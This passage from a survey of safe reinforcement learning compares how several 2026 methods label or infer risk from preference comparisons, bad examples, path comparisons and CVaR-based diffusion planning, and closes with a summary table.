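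The results also give some support to graded labels. On the 11 tasks where both methods stayed within budget, policies trained on the top-scoring runs had an average cost of 0.46 times the budget, compared with 0.53 for policies trained on every run within the budget. The difference is small, but its direction makes sense. Haroon and Fleming attribute the difference to the score, which ranks runs by their distance from the budget, whereas selecting runs by a yes-or-no label includes even those just under it.

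### Learning a cost from comparisons

A person who can't put a number on danger can often still tell which of two runs was safer. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, learn a cost function from such comparisons, together with a safe-or-unsafe label for each run. They model the probability that someone judges run 1 to be safer than run 2 as

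P = 1 / (1 + exp(C₁ − C₂))

where C₁ and C₂ are the learned total costs. This is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which Haroon and Fleming also use for their clips. Runs with equal costs have a probability of 50%, and a run whose cost is lower by 2 has an 88% chance of being the one judged safer. Training minimises −log P for the choices people actually made.

Comparisons between runs show which has the higher cost, but not by how much. Suppose three runs have true costs of 1, 2 and 30, and the model learns costs of 1, 2 and 3. It ranks every pair correctly, but the true average cost is 11 and the learned average is 2. If the limit on the average were 5, a dangerous policy would look safe. Li and colleagues argue that this problem is common because one violation often leads to others, so a few runs have very high total costs.

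Their remedy is a "dead zone" above the safety limit, which is zero on the learned scale. The usual loss for an unsafe run is log(1 + exp(−C)), which pushes its learned cost C above zero. They replace it with log(1 + exp(m − C)), where m is the width of the dead zone, so the push stays strong until the cost is well above m. For an unsafe run with a learned cost of 2, a dead zone of width 3 makes the push about six times as strong.

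Li and colleagues prove that, from the same starting point, this loss always gives unsafe runs a higher learned cost than the usual loss does. This makes the tail of the learned costs heavier, but they don't prove that it matches the true tail. Whether it does depends on the choice of m. They also report that their method achieves better safety and reward than competing methods on benchmarks. The method isn't entirely offline, since it refines the cost function with new comparisons while the policy trains.

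### A few bad examples

Collecting examples of what to avoid may be easier than comparing many pairs. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, use a small set of bad runs, such as recordings of drivers running red lights, and a large set of runs whose safety is unknown and varies. From these they learn a cost between 0 and 1 for each combination of state and action. For a bad run with total cost C_bad and a mixed run with total cost C_mix, the loss is

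−log( exp(C_bad) / (exp(C_bad) + exp(C_mix)) )

This is the Bradley–Terry model again, but it always treats the bad run as more dangerous. A second loss encourages steps from the same short stretch of a run to have similar representations. The policy then learns to imitate the mixed runs while keeping its learned cost below a limit.

Some pairs will be in the wrong order because the mixed set also includes dangerous runs. If a tenth of the mixed runs are typically as bad as the bad examples, about half of the comparisons involving them will be wrong, which is 5% of all comparisons. Burnwal and colleagues found that such errors did not harm performance. On average across speed-limit and navigation tasks, their policies kept rewards high and beat the best competing method by a factor of nearly 2.8, apparently in cost.

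The method assumes that every run in both sets earned a high reward so, like MoMo, it isn't suited to logs from unskilled operators.

### Comparing paths in the same scene

In *CHOP* (Seneviratne, An and colleagues, 2026), people compare paths a robot could have taken from the same place. Each scene is a single image from the robot's camera, with four options. One is the path the robot took, and two are copies of it rotated to the left and right. The fourth is either a path to a spot a person picked in the image or a command to stop.

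The four paths in each scene make six pairs, so the 187,920 scenes produced 1,127,520 comparisons. The policy learns to reproduce the path that wins the most comparisons. In a tie, the person's suggested path takes priority, then the recorded one. On a dataset of recorded robot journeys, training existing navigation policies this way reduced near-collisions by 49.7% on average. In tests with a real four-legged robot, collisions and human interventions fell by 45.7%.

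Comparing paths within one scene avoids two problems with the CVaR label. In a narrow corridor, all four paths have to pass close to the walls, so none is marked down for it. Luck also matters less, because people judge what might happen on each path rather than what did. They can see that a robot is about to pass a dog or a closed door, even if nothing went wrong in the recorded run.

However, the winner is only the best of four paths, which might all be dangerous. The label doesn't show whether it won easily or narrowly. People also weigh progress towards the goal when they choose the path that is "safer or more appropriate", so a user can't ask for more caution later.

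### Measuring risk when planning

*RS-Diffuser* (Gong, 2026) instead leaves risk out of the labels and calculates it when the robot makes a plan. (This is Shiqiang Gong, not the Ze Gong who worked on the two methods above.) Each step in the training data has a reward that includes penalties for danger. A network learns to predict the distribution of the total reward that could follow a plan, as a list of quantiles.

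The planner is a *diffusion model*, which gradually turns random noise into a path, here over 20 steps. At each step, the program averages the lowest predicted quantiles to get the CVaR of the reward, then adjusts the path slightly to increase this average. The user chooses what share of outcomes to average, such as the worst 10%, which Gong writes as α = 0.1. Averaging all the outcomes makes the planner risk-neutral, and averaging only the best ones makes it risk-seeking.

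In one test, the shortest path for a simulated four-legged robot crossed a hazardous area. With RS-Diffuser, the robot spent 269 time steps there per run, compared with 292 for the best competing method and 1,854 for a method that ignores risk. The first two results vary enough between training runs that the 23-step gap between them may be noise.

The user sets what share of the worst outcomes the planner considers. On a simulated running robot, lowering this share from 20% to 5% raised the average reward in the worst tenth of runs from 271 to 305, as intended. The mean reward over all runs fell from 452 to 408.

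RS-Diffuser's setting has a clearer meaning than MoMo's Δ because 10% is the same share of outcomes in any dataset, whereas the meaning of Δ = 0.5 depends on the other runs. But Δ controls how much exposure to danger the user accepts, while RS-Diffuser's setting controls how much weight the planner gives to unlucky outcomes.

If each of the two routes around the table had a certain outcome, all of a route's quantiles would be equal, so its CVaR would equal its mean at every level. RS-Diffuser would then choose the same route at every setting, and which one it chose would depend on how the rewards balance time against closeness. In practice, errors in the predicted distribution could give the setting some effect. Δ is designed for this kind of choice because it lets the user change that balance after training.

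For policies P and Q, where the danger depends on chance, RS-Diffuser's setting is more useful because it could switch the plan from P's route to Q's. Unlike MoMo, RS-Diffuser can avoid mistaking lucky runs for cautious ones if its data contain enough runs in which the door opened. It could lose this advantage if the states include the door's position, because the planner could then produce a plan in which the door stays shut.

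### The schemes side by side

In the table, a graded label has more than two safety levels. A label reflects severity if it shows how dangerous a run's worst moments were.

| Scheme | Information needed | What the label records | Graded? | Reflects severity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syed and colleagues | Cost of every step | Average cost of the worst steps | Yes | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues | Cost and reward of every step | Total cost still to come | Yes | Partly, since many mild steps can equal a few severe ones |
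| Gong and colleagues | Total cost and reward of every run | Desirable or undesirable | No | No |
| Haroon and Fleming | Clip comparisons and 200 budget checks | Kept or discarded | No, but the underlying score is | No |
| Li and colleagues | Comparisons of runs, and a safe-or-unsafe label for each | Learned total cost | Yes | Partly, since comparisons show order but not size |
| Burnwal and colleagues | A few bad runs and many mixed ones | Known to be bad, or unknown | No | No |
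| Seneviratne and colleagues | Comparisons of four paths per scene | Best path in the scene | No | No |
| Gong | Reward for every step | No risk label | Only the user's setting is | Only if the rewards penalise it |
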